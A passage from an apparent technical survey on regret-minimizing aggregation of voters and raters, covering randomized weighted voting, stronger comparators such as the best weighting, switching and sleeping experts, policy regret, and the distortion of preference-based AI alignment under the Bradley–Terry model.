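Haghtalab and colleagues get around the jump by making the weights random. In each round, their algorithm uses Hedge to compute a probability for each voter from past losses, draws one voter according to those probabilities, and gives that voter all the weight. The expected loss equals the average of the voters' own losses, weighted by the same probabilities, so Hedge's guarantee applies and regret is of order $\sqrt{T\ln N}$. This works for any voting rule that treats voters alike apart from their weights.

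However, the algorithm keeps the voting rule only in a formal sense, because it never combines two people's rankings. If the rule elects everyone's first choice when all voters agree, as most rules do, the outcome is the first choice of one randomly drawn person. *Towards Group Learning* (Abramowitz and Mattei, 2022) makes a similar point about the family of algorithms that includes Hedge, describing a step of such an algorithm as a dictatorship with a randomly drawn dictator, in contrast to a weighted majority vote.

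In the 2018 version of their paper, Haghtalab and colleagues say that the guarantee for a randomly drawn voter doesn't extend to the best fixed set of weights in hindsight. They leave open which other voting rules would let randomized weights match that comparator.

When the system observes only the winning option's loss, as with the engineers' prototypes, it has to estimate the voters' losses. Like Hao and Duan's version that queries one rater per round, the algorithm divides the observed loss by the probability of drawing the voter it followed, and records zero for everyone else. If a voter had a 5 per cent chance of being drawn and the winner's loss is 0.4, the estimate for that voter is 8. This is far too high in that round but correct on average, since 5 per cent of 8 is 0.4.

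EXP3, a standard algorithm for limited feedback, works similarly but needs to see the drawn voter's own loss, which isn't always available here. If the voting rule is a lottery, a voter's loss is an average over several options, and the system sees the loss of only one. Haghtalab and colleagues show that this observed loss equals the voter's loss on average, which is enough for the proof.

The estimates are noisy, however. In expectation, the weighted average of their squares can be as large as $N$, whereas with full information it is at most 1. The bound becomes

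$$\frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T N}{2}, \qquad\text{which is } \sqrt{2TN\ln N} \text{ at the best } \eta.$$

For 100 voters and 10,000 rounds, this is about 3,035, or 0.30 per round. Reaching 0.03 per round takes a million rounds.

### Weights that follow from the record

Haghtalab and colleagues expect voters to prefer weights that depend only on past performance, not on a lottery. They prove that with such weights, almost no deterministic voting rule can be no-regret in the worst case. The only exceptions are rules that elect the same option after every unanimous vote, whatever the voters want. Under such a rule all voters have the same loss, so regret is zero, but no reasonable rule behaves like this.

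The proof resembles Orabona's two-rater counterexample because in both, the opponent can predict what the system will do. The opponent picks two rankings that would elect different options if every voter submitted the same one. It assigns the first ranking to voter 1 and the second to everyone else. It then works out which option will win and gives that option a loss of 1 and every other option a loss of 0.

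The system loses 1 in every round. But voter 1 and the others would have elected different options on their own, so at least one voter loses nothing. Together the voters lose at most $N-1$ per round, so the best voter loses at most $(N-1)/N$ per round on average. Regret is therefore at least $T/N$.

For 100 voters, that is only 0.01 per round. The same argument gives a much larger value if the opponent splits an even number of voters into two equal camps. The best voter then loses at most $T/2$, as in the two-rater counterexample, so regret is at least $T/2$. The factor of 2 in the mistake bound also makes that bound useless when the best voter is wrong half the time.

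Real voters and markets are rarely this hostile. Liu and Etesami combine weights computed from the record with an ordinary majority vote, which the theorem rules out. Their algorithm is still no-regret because they assume that each expert has a fixed accuracy, which the system can learn. Their simpler algorithm gives every expert one vote and gradually removes those who don't help the committee. Its regret grows only like $N\ln T/\tilde\epsilon^2$, where $\tilde\epsilon$ is the smallest difference in accuracy between any two experts. In a simulation with 20 experts, the best committee had nine members and was 99.2 per cent accurate, and the algorithm reached 98.0 per cent. A designer therefore needs to put randomness somewhere in the system only if they don't trust that accuracy is stable.

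### Moving the lottery into the voting rule

If the voting rule is itself randomized, the weights can sometimes be deterministic. A positional scoring rule gives an option points for its place in each ranking. With three options, for example, the Borda rule gives 2, 1 and 0 points. The randomized form adds up each option's weighted points and selects an option with probability proportional to its total.

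Suppose one voter has weight 0.6 and ranks the options A, B, C, while another has weight 0.4 and ranks them B, C, A. The first voter alone would give A a chance of 2/3 and B 1/3. The second alone would give B a chance of 2/3 and C 1/3. Together they give A 40 per cent, B about 47 per cent and C about 13 per cent. Drawing one voter, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and using only that voter's lottery would give the same chances.

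This equivalence is enough to prove the result. Haghtalab and colleagues use Hedge's probabilities as the weights, so each option is exactly as likely to win as before, and the regret bounds still hold for both kinds of feedback. Because the lottery is an average over voters, no fixed set of weights can do better than the best single voter.

Low regret may not mean much here, because the lottery also makes the comparator worse. Suppose one of ten options has loss 0, the rest have loss 1, and one expert voter always ranks the good option first. Under Borda, first place earns 9 of the 45 points, so even if everybody voted like this expert, the lottery would choose the good option only 20 per cent of the time. The expert's loss is therefore 0.8 per round, and a system with zero regret could choose a bad option four times out of five.

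Randomized plurality, which gives points only for first place, doesn't have this problem, because the expert's loss would be zero. But the rule ignores everything below each voter's first choice, and it amounts to following one voter chosen at random, with probability proportional to weight.

Under some lotteries, the options' chances still jump too much when the majority changes. Haghtalab and colleagues consider rules under which a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other by majority vote, is always more likely to be chosen than any other option, by at least a fixed gap $\delta$. For example, randomized Copeland chooses each option with probability proportional to the number of pairwise votes it wins, which gives a gap of $2/(m(m-1))$ for $m$ options. With enough voters, no deterministic method of weighting them is no-regret under these rules.

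In this proof, the opponent sorts the voters by weight and puts the heaviest into one camp until that camp holds just over half the total weight. That camp ranks $a$ first and $b$ second, and everyone else ranks $b$ first and $a$ second. The opponent gives $a$ a loss of 1, $b$ a loss of 0 and all other options a loss of $\frac{1}{2}$. Since $a$ is the weighted Condorcet winner, the system's loss is at least $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\delta}{2}$.

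The first camp contains the heaviest voters, so it can't include many more than half the voters, and the average voter's loss is therefore at most $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\delta}{3}$. The system falls behind the average voter by at least $\delta/6$ per round, and behind the best voter by at least as much. Under randomized Copeland with three options, $\delta/6$ is 0.056 and the theorem requires 11 voters. With ten options, the bound falls to 0.004 and the theorem requires 137 voters.

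### What can voters be told?

With randomized weights, the voter with the best record can have no say in a particular decision. The designer can still explain the probabilities, because a formula computes them from the record, and anyone with the past losses can check them. But "you had a 40 per cent chance of deciding this, and someone else was drawn" is harder to accept than "your vote counted for 40 per cent".

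Randomizing the voting rule makes the weights easy to explain, but then chance affects which option wins. Haghtalab and colleagues prefer this arrangement, partly because some randomized rules remove voters' incentive to misreport their rankings. The randomness is a bigger drawback for some decisions than for others. A company that develops one prototype a year might find a lottery hard to defend. A language model already draws its answers from a probability distribution, so a lottery over answers would change less.

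### One person, one vote

Weighting people's votes by performance departs from the principle of "one person, one vote", which the US Supreme Court upheld in *Reynolds v. Sims* in 1964. Haghtalab and colleagues point out that unequal votes are nevertheless common, as when shareholders get one vote per share. Less appealing precedents include Sweden's system of 1866, which gave some very wealthy voters as many as 5,000 votes, and a later Belgian system that gave extra votes for wealth and education. Haghtalab and colleagues call these attempts to measure merit silly, but they defend weighting votes by merit if merit means the quality of a person's past votes.

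They say their approach is best suited to repeated decisions about objective matters. This is because the regret formula gives each option a single loss that applies to every voter. When engineers disagree about a prototype, sales figures can settle who was right. But when raters disagree about whether an answer should be blunt or gentle, someone has to supply the losses, and a voter's weight then measures agreement with that person. The group of voters must also stay the same throughout, so the approach suits a small investment partnership better than a changing pool of crowdworkers.

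Even for factual questions, weighting by skill can give a competent minority too much power, a concern that Baharad, Nitzan and Segal-Halevi (2022) discuss in *One person, one weight*. In an example from Abramowitz and Mattei, five independent experts with accuracies of 60, 60, 60, 70 and 90 per cent answer a yes-or-no question. The most accurate weighted vote gives an expert with accuracy $p$ a weight equal to their log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The best expert's weight is then larger than the other four combined, so that expert always decides. The group is right 90 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent under equal votes.

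The dictatorship contributes almost nothing to this gain. If a less reliable judge sets the weights, the weights are closer together, and the other four can outvote the best expert when they all agree. The group is then right 89.8 per cent of the time. Limiting anyone's weight to just under half could therefore reduce accuracy only slightly in a case like this.

*Perpetual Voting* (2021) describes rules that use history in the opposite way, raising the weight of voters who were neglected in past decisions and lowering the weight of those who have mostly got what they wanted. This makes more sense when people want different things, because losing a vote is then not evidence of poor judgement.

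### Where the record comes from

Later work has applied performance weights in several settings, which differ in the evidence of who was right. Leonardos, Reijsbergen and Piliouras (2019), in *Weighted Voting on the Blockchain*, study the committees that approve new blocks of transactions on some blockchains. Approval usually takes two thirds of the votes, so members who go offline can stall the system. Leonardos and colleagues weight each member's vote by a score based on past votes, and suspend anyone whose score stays too low after a grace period. In their simulations, this made committees more reliable, even when over a third of members weren't voting properly. They warn that the scores reduce anonymity and could concentrate power.

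*LLM-Based SQL Generation* (2026) uses weighted majority voting among language models that write database queries. A model loses weight when its query is wrong or, if no correct answer is available, when the query fails to run. The second test is much weaker, since a query can run and still return the wrong data.

A group without any record could use a test instead. *Endogenous Epistemic Weighting under Heterogeneous Information* (Manfredi, 2026) proposes a scheme in which participants write and review quiz questions about the issue, answer questions written by others, and receive limited voting weights based on their scores. Manfredi proves that whenever ability varies, weights that rise with ability improve the average quality of the combined signal. The evidence that decisions also become more accurate comes from numerical examples, and the analysis does not cover attempts to manipulate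 the quiz.

One can also estimate voters' skill without knowing any right answers, by comparing how they vote across many questions. Baharad, Goldberger and colleagues (2011) proposed this in *Beyond Condorcet*, and *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) does something similar for groups of language models. Like Huang and colleagues' reliability estimates, both methods can lower a voter's weight for being right when most others are wrong.

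## Stronger comparators built from the same raters: weightings, switches and specialists

Developers can use the same reports and outcomes that identify the best single rater to measure a system against the best weighted average of its raters, the best sequence of raters when accuracy changes, or the best rater on each topic. Each of these standards allows following one rater throughout, so its lowest total loss is never higher than the best single rater's. A system can therefore match its best single rater while its regret against these standards grows steadily.

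### How an average can beat everyone in it

The identity that compares a plain average with its raters also holds for unequal weights. Let rater $i$ report $x_i$ with weight $w_i$, where the weights add up to 1, and let $\bar{x}$ be the weighted average. Write each rater's error as $(x_i - \bar{x}) + (\bar{x} - y)$, square it, multiply by $w_i$ and add up over the raters. The cross term is zero because the weighted deviations from a weighted average cancel, which leaves

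$$(\bar{x}-y)^2 = \sum_i w_i (x_i-y)^2 - \sum_i w_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2.$$

The last term, the spread of the reports, doesn't depend on the outcome $y$. If two raters report 0.4 and 0.8, the loss of their average, 0.6, is 0.04 lower than the mean of their two losses, whichever answer turns out to be better.

Freund, Schapire and colleagues distinguish two comparators in *Using and combining predictors that specialize*. The first draws a rater at random from a fixed distribution and incurs the expected loss. If all raters report in every round, it can't beat the best single rater, because an average of losses is never below the smallest. The second incurs the loss of the raters' weighted average report, and it can beat the best single rater. Under squared loss, the gap between the two comparators is exactly the weighted variance of the reports.

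It takes little for a mixture to win. Suppose the best rater's errors are $e_{t,1}$ and another rater's are $e_{t,j}$. Moving a little weight to the second rater lowers the total loss whenever

$$\sum_t e_{t,1}\,e_{t,j} < \sum_t e_{t,1}^2.$$

Two raters with the same total loss satisfy this condition unless their reports are identical. A worse rater can also help if they make mistakes on different prompts from the better rater.

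*Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* gives a similar example from investing. One stock doubles on even days and halves on odd days, and a second does the opposite. Neither gains anything in the long run, but an investor who splits their money equally between them every morning grows it by 25 per cent a day.

### Ten raters over a million rounds

Suppose the first answer is better with probability 0.6, independently in every round. Ten raters each report 0.6 plus an independent error that averages zero. The error's variance is 0.04 for nine of them (they might report 0.4 or 0.8 with equal probability) and 0.03 for the tenth. Because the outcome is uncertain, even a report of exactly 0.6 would lose 0.24 per round on average, and a rater's error adds its variance to that loss.

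| Way of deciding | Expected loss per round | Regret against the best rater after 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One of the nine | 0.28 | 10,000 |
| Best rater | 0.27 | 0 |
| Multiplicative weights | 0.264 on average, rising to 0.27 | −6,300 |
| Equal average | 0.2439 | −26,100 |
| Best fixed weighting | 0.24387 | −26,129 |

Averaging ten independent errors reduces the variance to 0.0039, so the equal average has strongly negative regret. The best fixed weighting, which gives the tenth rater 12.9 per cent of the weight and each of the others 9.7 per cent, hardly improves on the equal average.

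The multiplicative row uses Hao and Duan's update with the step size that their theorem sets for this horizon. The tenth rater gradually gains weight, reaching half the total after about 154,000 rounds and 99 per cent after about 475,000. The system then loses almost 0.27 per round, and over the whole run it loses about 19,800 more than the equal average. The regret that the theorem bounds is still far below the permitted 3,200.

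An algorithm with a stronger guarantee can do even worse. Vovk and Zhdanov's algorithm would never fall more than 1.15 behind the best rater, but it uses a much larger step and would settle on that rater within about 10,000 rounds. Its total loss would be close to 270,000, compared with 243,900 for the equal average. In the 2026 paper, Hao and Duan fault the median for not giving full credit to the most accurate worker, but here giving that worker full credit increases the loss.

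But if the nine all made the same error in each round, the equal average would lose 0.2727, slightly more than the best rater. The best weighting would then give the tenth rater 57 per cent of the weight and lose 0.2571.

### Crowds and their best members

Research on crowds supports averaging, though not always over everyone. In *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale*, the crowd's answer to each question was the median or the most popular choice. It ranked on average at about the 65th percentile of individual answers, so roughly a third of people did better on a typical question, though not necessarily the same people each time. The crowd did at least modestly better than average on every question, while even the best individuals sometimes did poorly. This consistency matters for regret, which adds up losses over many rounds.

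Other studies favour a smaller group with good records. Duke Fuqua's *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?* describes work by Soll, Larrick and Mannes, who recommend averaging only the top judges when past performance can be used to rank them. Their data included economists' forecasts going back to 1968. *The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds* used millions of fantasy soccer predictions and found that small crowds chosen in advance beat the larger one. It also found that many players would have done better by copying someone who had done well before, which gives some support to following an individual. *Getting More Wisdom from the Crowd*, by Huang, Broomell and Golman, notes that judges can be weighted more precisely when their accuracy is stable and known.

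If raters' errors are independent and average zero, adding a rater to an equal average of $k$ others lowers the loss as long as the newcomer's error variance is below $2 + 1/k$ times the group's average variance. A rater with twice the group's average error variance is therefore still worth including. In the ten-rater example, keeping only the best five would raise the loss from 0.2439 to 0.2476.

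### Learning the best weights

To compete with the best weighting, a system has to reward raters for improving the average, which is different from being accurate on their own. The exponentiated gradient algorithm does this by changing one quantity in Hedge. It replaces the rater's loss with the slope of the system's loss in that rater's weight:

$$w_{t+1,i} \propto w_{t,i}\, e^{-\eta\, g_{t,i}}, \qquad g_{t,i} = 2(\bar{x}_t - y_t)\,x_{t,i}.$$

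If the average was too high, raters with high reports lose the most weight.

In the ten-rater example, the expected value of $g_{t,i}$ is twice the rater's weight times the variance of their error, so the penalty grows with the weight. The weights stop moving once the penalties are equal, which happens at the best weighting. Under the ordinary multiplicative update, the expected losses are 0.27 and 0.28 whatever the weights are, so the weights keep drifting towards one rater.

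*Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* bounds the regret of exponentiated gradient against the best fixed weighting by $2G\sqrt{2T\ln N}$, where $G$ is the largest possible slope. With reports between 0 and 1, $G$ is 2. For ten raters and a million rounds, the bound is about 8,600, or 0.0086 per round. Adding this to the best weighting's loss gives at most 0.2525, so the system is guaranteed to beat the best rater by a clear margin. The system is first guaranteed to beat the best rater at a horizon of about 108,000 rounds.

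Another algorithm, online Newton step, also keeps track of how the slopes for different raters vary together. Its regret grows only with the logarithm of $T$:

$$5\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + GD\right) N \ln T.$$

Here $G$ limits the length of the whole vector of slopes, $D$ is the greatest distance between two weightings, and $\alpha$ measures how curved the loss is (½ for squared loss). The bound grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, but its other factors are large. With ten raters and a million rounds, it is about 7,600, only a little better than exponentiated gradient's. With 100 raters, it becomes the smaller of the two only after about 640 million rounds.

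*Approximate Convex Optimization by Online Game Playing* lists an algorithm with regret of order $\frac{1}{\alpha}N\ln T$, or about 2,800 for 100 raters after a million rounds. But it needs more computation in each round.

Developers who mainly want the benefit of plain averaging can add the equal average to the list as an eleventh rater. This raises Vovk and Zhdanov's bound only from 1.15 to 1.20, and the system then loses at most about 243,901 in the ten-rater example. Developers could also add averages of smaller groups, since the bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

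### Averaging log odds

A weighted average of probabilities can dilute strong evidence. If one rater gives an answer a 0.1 per cent chance and another gives it 50 per cent, the ordinary average is about 25 per cent. Logarithmic pooling averages their log odds instead, which gives about 3 per cent. For outcomes $j$, the pooled probability is

$$p^*_j = c\prod_i (p^i_j)^{w_i},$$

where $c$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

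This method suits log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurred. Taking logarithms of the formula shows that the pool's loss is the raters' weighted average loss minus $\ln c$. The gain $\ln c$ is never negative and doesn't depend on the outcome, so it plays the same role as the spread does under squared loss.

Neyman and Roughgarden (2022), in *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, study how to compete with the best fixed weights in such a pool. They first show this is impossible if reports and outcomes can be arbitrary. With two raters, one must start with at least half the weight. An opponent can make that rater assign probability $e^{-T}$ to the event that then occurs, while the other assigns ½. The system loses about $T/2$ in that round. The second rater is perfect from then on, so the system can never make up the loss.

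They therefore assume that raters are calibrated, meaning that events to which a rater gives a 10 per cent chance happen 10 per cent of the time. The opponent can still choose how the raters' reports are related. Under this assumption, their algorithm's expected regret is of order $\sqrt{T}\log T$. The result also holds for roughly calibrated raters, as long as none understates an outcome's probability by more than a constant factor.

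The constants in the proof are so large that, for ten raters and two outcomes, the bound doesn't drop below the loss from always reporting 50 per cent until about 120 billion rounds. The theorem shows that learning is possible but gives little indication of how fast it happens. Preference data also pose a practical obstacle because they usually record a choice, not a probability. If a choice counts as a report of 0 or 1, one mistaken rater with any weight can make the pool's loss infinite.

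For ordinary averages under log loss, Neyman and Roughgarden point to earlier work by Vovk and Watkins that achieves logarithmic regret without assuming calibration.

### Raters whose accuracy changes

A fixed comparator is weak when raters improve, tire or fall behind on the subject. Suppose rater A loses 0.1 per round in the first half of a run and 0.3 in the second, and rater B does the reverse. Each averages 0.2, but switching from A to B halfway through would average 0.1. Under the multiplicative update, A builds up a lead in the first half that B needs the whole second half to erase, so a system could follow A almost to the end and still have no regret against the best fixed rater.

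*Tracking the Best Expert* (Herbster and Warmuth, 1998) compares the system with the best division of the run into segments, each with its own rater. Its method, fixed share, adds a step to the weight update that takes a small fraction of every rater's weight and divides the total equally among all raters. If the fraction is 0.001 and there are 100 raters, no rater's weight falls below about 1/100,000 of the total. With the step size that suits squared loss, a rater at that minimum can catch up with the leader in about 29 rounds if their loss becomes 0.2 per round lower than the leader's.

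With $k$ switches, the extra loss is of order $k\log N + k\log(T/k)$, roughly the logarithm of the number of possible schedules. A schedule specifies when the switches happen and which rater to follow in each segment. For 100 raters, 10,000 rounds and nine switches, an algorithm that kept a weight for every schedule would have a squared-loss regret of at most 58, compared with at most 2.3 when regret is measured against the best fixed rater. Fixed share keeps only one weight per rater instead of one per schedule.

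### Raters who know only some topics

A rater's accuracy can also depend on the subject. Freund and colleagues let raters "sleep" on prompts outside their field. In each round, the system averages only the reports of raters who are awake. When the outcome arrives, it updates only those raters' weights, then rescales them so that their total stays the same.

Regret against a rater counts only the rounds in which that rater was awake because, as *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* (2026) puts it, the comparison is meaningful only there. On those rounds, the system's total loss exceeds the rater's by at most $\ln N$ under log loss and $\frac{1}{2}\ln N$ under squared loss. For example, if one driver knows only the north of a city and another is an expert on the south, the system has to do nearly as well as the first driver in the north and the second in the south.

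If topics don't overlap, running a separate system for each is simpler. With 20 topics and 100 raters, total regret is then at most 46. Treating every combination of rater and topic as a separate sleeper raises that limit to 76. Sleepers are more useful when topics overlap, as with a question about Spanish tax law, which belongs to both a language and a profession.

The specialist method also handles raters who come and go, because the system can treat anyone who hasn't labelled a prompt as asleep. *Advancing subgroup fairness via sleeping experts* (2019), which uses the method to give social groups their own regret guarantees, notes that new experts can join at any time. Freund and colleagues also use it to handle switching, by creating a specialist for each rater and each possible time interval. Their version doesn't require the number of switches or the length of the run to be known in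 advance, but its bound is somewhat larger.

Someone still has to decide which specialists should be awake. *Contribution of expert aggregation to temperature prediction part II* (2025) uses a classifier to choose which of three sets of forecasters to wake, and the regret bound increases with the number of misclassifications. A language-model developer who assigned prompts to topics automatically would face the same problem.

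### When following a rater would have changed the prompts

All these comparators use the reports and outcomes that actually occurred. In Hao and Duan's 2024 scheme, however, the model from the previous round generates the next pairs of answers. If the system had followed the best rater from the start, it would have trained a different model, which would have produced different pairs from the ones used to score that rater.

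Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, define a measure for such cases. Let $X_t$ be the rater the system follows in round $t$, and let the loss $f_t$ depend on all choices so far. Ordinary regret against rater $y$ is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(X_1,\dots,X_{t-1},X_t) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(X_1,\dots,X_{t-1},y),$$

which changes the choice in one round at a time and keeps the system's own history. Policy regret replaces the history too:

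$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(X_1,\dots,X_t) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(y,\dots,y).$$

The difference matters because a system can have low ordinary regret by making every option do badly. Arora and colleagues describe an algorithm that finds an action after which every option has the maximum loss, and keeps repeating it. Its regret stops growing, though it is "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad". Something similar could happen by accident in training. If a model's two answers became almost identical, customers would choose between them almost at random, and no rater could predict their choices with a loss much below 0.25. The system would match its best rater on these pairs, even if that rater would have steered the model away from producing them.

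No algorithm can guarantee low policy regret in general. Arora and colleagues prove this with an opponent that sets the system's losses in all later rounds based only on its first action. A system that chooses wrongly at the start loses 1 in every later round, yet its ordinary regret is zero because no later choice would have helped.

If the losses depend only on the last few rounds, the system can address this by following one choice for a block of rounds, feeding the block's average loss to an ordinary algorithm, and then choosing again. The effects of earlier choices wear off early in each block, so the average mostly reflects the current choice. When the system receives only the loss of the rater it followed, policy regret grows like $T^{2/3}$ instead of $\sqrt{T}$.

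Whether training has such a short memory depends on how developers do it. Hao and Duan fit each round's model on fresh labels, relative to the same reference model, so the influence of early rounds probably fades. If developers instead kept training one model, an early mistake could last. Ordinary regret is easier to defend in Hao and Duan's 2026 scheme, where the answers concern checkable facts. Even there, an answer may affect the facts, as when a navigation service tells many drivers that a road is clear and so adds to the traffic on it.

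Policy regret is also limited by the loss, which measures only how well outcomes are predicted. Outcomes are easy to predict when one answer is good and the other is gibberish, so a rater whose influence led the model to produce such pairs would look excellent. To find out which rater would have led to better answers, someone would have to score the answers directly.

### What the stronger guarantees cost

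Richer comparators need more rounds before their guarantees become useful. The table shows how many rounds bring the bound down to 0.01 per round with 100 raters. The first four rows assume squared loss and reports from every rater. The last two allow any loss between 0 and 1 but assume that the system sees only the loss of the rater it followed.

| Comparator | Rounds needed |
|---|---|
| Best fixed rater | 230 |
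| Best rater on each of 20 separate topics | 4,600 |
| Best sequence of raters with nine switches | 5,500 |
| Best fixed weighting, by exponentiated gradient | 1.5 million |
| Best fixed rater, one loss seen per round | 32 million |
| The same, by policy regret, when losses depend on the current and previous rounds | 26 billion |

These worst-case figures don't include the comparator's own loss. In the ten-rater example, an aggregator that is 0.02 behind the best weighting does better than one that exactly matches the best rater.

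These comparators also require different data. To find the best rater, developers need each rater's total loss. The best weighting also depends on whose errors cancel, and 100 raters form 4,950 pairs to compare. Two raters who never judge the same prompts provide no direct evidence of whether their errors cancel. To find the best rater for each topic, developers need enough outcomes on every topic, and collecting them could take years for a rare one.

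With weekly rounds, even the 230 rounds needed to reach the target for the best fixed rater would take more than four years. If outcomes arrived one prompt at a time, at 1,000 a week, a system could reach the target for nine switches in under six weeks, but the target for the best weighting would still take 28 years. When raters are similar and their errors are mostly independent, an equal average comes close to the best weighting without any learning.

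## The policy with the highest average utility

When raters disagree about whether an answer should be blunt or gentle, no later event will show which of them was right. A developer can still ask which way of answering would serve people best on average, and measure regret against the policy with the highest average utility.

Under this standard, raters are a sample of the population, like the respondents in an opinion poll. A hundred raters might represent ten million users. The system doesn't look for a single rater to follow, and a rater with unusual tastes isn't making a mistake. But the raters need to resemble the users, which matters much less when the aim is to find the most accurate forecaster.

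The case for this comparator is that it counts everyone equally but gives strong preferences more weight than weak ones. A bare majority can't impose a policy for a tiny gain if the rest would lose a great deal. Someone who knew they would be one of the users, but not which one, would also have a reason to choose this policy, because it gives them the highest expected utility.

### Average utility and distortion

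Let $u(x)$ be a user's utility for answer $x$, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average utility of the answer, $U(x)$, is the mean of $u(x)$ over all users. The average utility of a policy $\pi$, written $U(\pi)$, is the mean of $U(x)$ over the answers that the policy gives. If $\pi^*$ is the best policy and the system uses $\pi_t$ in round $t$, its regret is

$$R(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[U(\pi^*) - U(\pi_t)\big].$$

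If raters could report their utilities, this would be an ordinary polling problem. The standard error of an average over $n$ randomly chosen raters is at most $0.5/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.05 for 100 raters and 0.005 for 10,000. With enough raters, a system could bring its regret per round arbitrarily close to zero.

Raters usually report only which of two answers they prefer, however. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how much average utility a system can lose because of this. They use distortion, a measure from voting theory, which is a ratio instead of a difference:

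$$\text{distortion} = \text{worst case over populations of } \frac{U(\pi^*)}{U(\pi)}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy that the aggregation rule produces from an unlimited number of comparisons. A distortion of 1 means the rule always finds a best policy. A distortion of 2.5 means it always achieves at least 40 per cent of the best average utility.

A bound on distortion also bounds regret. If distortion is at most $D$, the system loses at most $(1 - 1/D)\,U(\pi^*)$ per round. With $D = 2.5$, this bound is 0.48 when the best policy is worth 0.8 to the average user, and 0.03 when it is worth 0.05. Distortion can therefore be high while regret is small if no answer is worth much to anyone.

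The ratio also depends on where the utility scale starts. If the best answer averages 0.2 and the system's answer averages 0.1, the ratio is 2. Adding 0.5 to every utility lowers the ratio to 1.17 but leaves the difference at 0.1. The right starting point can't be determined from comparisons, because they depend only on the difference between the two answers' utilities.

### Why random choices help

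Voting theorists usually assume that people always pick the option they value more, so a vote doesn't show how strongly someone feels. As a result, with $m$ options, even the best randomized voting rule has distortion that grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt{m}$, and the Borda rule has infinite distortion.

Gölz and colleagues assume instead that people choose with some randomness. A user prefers $x$ to $y$ with probability

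$$\sigma\big(\beta\,(u(x)-u(y))\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, except that each user has their own utilities. The temperature $\beta$ measures how closely choices follow utilities, and it is the same for everyone. At $\beta = 5$, a user picks a worthless answer over a perfect one 0.7 per cent of the time. If the utilities differ by only 0.1, the user picks the worse answer 38 per cent of the time.

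So choices carry information about how strong a preference is. If one user compared the same two answers many times, choosing afresh each time, the frequency of each choice would reveal the difference in utility. But a typical preference dataset holds only a few choices from each person, and Gölz and colleagues focus on the case where each user makes one. The system then learns what share of the population picks $x$ over $y$, which is the average of users' probabilities of picking $x$.

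Such an average can be enough in a simpler model by Caragiannis and Procaccia, which Gölz and colleagues cite. Each person votes for an option with probability equal to its utility, so the number of votes for an option is an unbiased estimate of its total utility. The Bradley–Terry model lacks this property because the curve $\sigma$ flattens out. At $\beta = 5$, a utility difference of 0.1 moves a user's probability 0.122 away from one half, while a difference of 1, ten times as large, moves it 0.493 away, only about four times as far.

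### Two populations with the same votes

This flattening lets different populations produce identical data. Take two answers, A and B, with $\beta = 5$.

| | Who values what | Average utility of A | Average utility of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | 19.9% value A at 1 and B at 0; 80.1% value A at 0 and B at 0.1 | 0.199 | 0.080 |
| Population 2 | 19.9% value B at 1 and A at 0; 80.1% value B at 0 and A at 0.1 | 0.080 | 0.199 |

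In population 1, the enthusiasts pick A 99.3 per cent of the time and the others pick it 37.8 per cent of the time, so A wins $0.199 \times 0.993 + 0.801 \times 0.378$ of the comparisons, which is one half. A also wins half the comparisons in population 2. If every user makes one comparison, the data from both populations look like fair coin tosses, yet the best answer is A in one population and B in the other. Halpern and colleagues point out that this can happen whenever choice probabilities don't rise linearly with the difference in utility.

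With two answers, a system can limit the loss in utility by choosing at random, which gives an average utility of 0.139 in either population, but this doesn't work when there are many answers. Suppose only one special answer has enthusiasts, and the majority values each of the others at 0.1. Every comparison is again equally likely to go either way, including those between two ordinary answers. The system therefore can't identify the special answer, and as the number of answers grows, its average utility falls towards 0.080 and the ratio rises towards 2.48.

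If the value of 0.1 shrinks towards zero, with the group sizes adjusted to keep every comparison even, the limit is

$$\kappa = \frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}},$$

or about 2.53 at $\beta = 5$. Gölz and colleagues prove that with one comparison per user, no aggregation rule can guarantee a lower distortion than $\kappa$ for every number of answers.

Their theorem concerns ratios, but their construction also lets us infer something about regret that isn't among their results. Suppose the same prompt comes up in every round with ten possible answers, and someone picks the special one at random beforehand. Any system that sees only these comparisons will choose the special answer a tenth of the time on average. It loses 0.107 per round, or 1,069 after 10,000 rounds and about 107,000 after a million. More comparisons don't help, because none of them contains information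 about which answer is special. A system can therefore have linear regret against the policy with the highest average utility, no matter how much data of this kind it collects.

The populations with the worst distortion don't have the worst regret. As the value of the ordinary answers approaches zero, the ratio approaches its maximum, but the difference shrinks to zero because hardly anyone values the special answer either. At $\beta = 5$, the difference is largest when the majority values the ordinary answers at about 0.35 and 42 per cent of users are enthusiasts. The special answer is then worth 0.21 more than the others.

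Regret isn't linear for every population. If all users had the same utilities, the best answer would win most comparisons against any worse answer, so a system would soon find it.

### How close do real methods come?

Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no other policy beats on average, has a distortion of exactly $\kappa$. No method can guarantee a lower distortion from one comparison per user.

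The proof is short. Let $p(x \succ y)$ be the share of users who pick $x$ over $y$. The curve $\sigma$ is steepest at zero, where a small difference in utility moves the probability by $\beta/4$ times that difference. When $x$ is worse than $y$, the curve lies below a straight line whose slope is smaller by a factor of $\kappa$. Averaging over users gives

$$p(x\succ y) - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{4}\Big(U(x) - \frac{U(y)}{\kappa}\Big).$$

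The Nash policy wins at least half its comparisons against any alternative, including $\pi^*$. If we draw $x$ from the Nash policy and $y$ from $\pi^*$, the left side is therefore at least zero on average, so $U(\pi^*)$ is at most $\kappa$ times the Nash policy's average utility.

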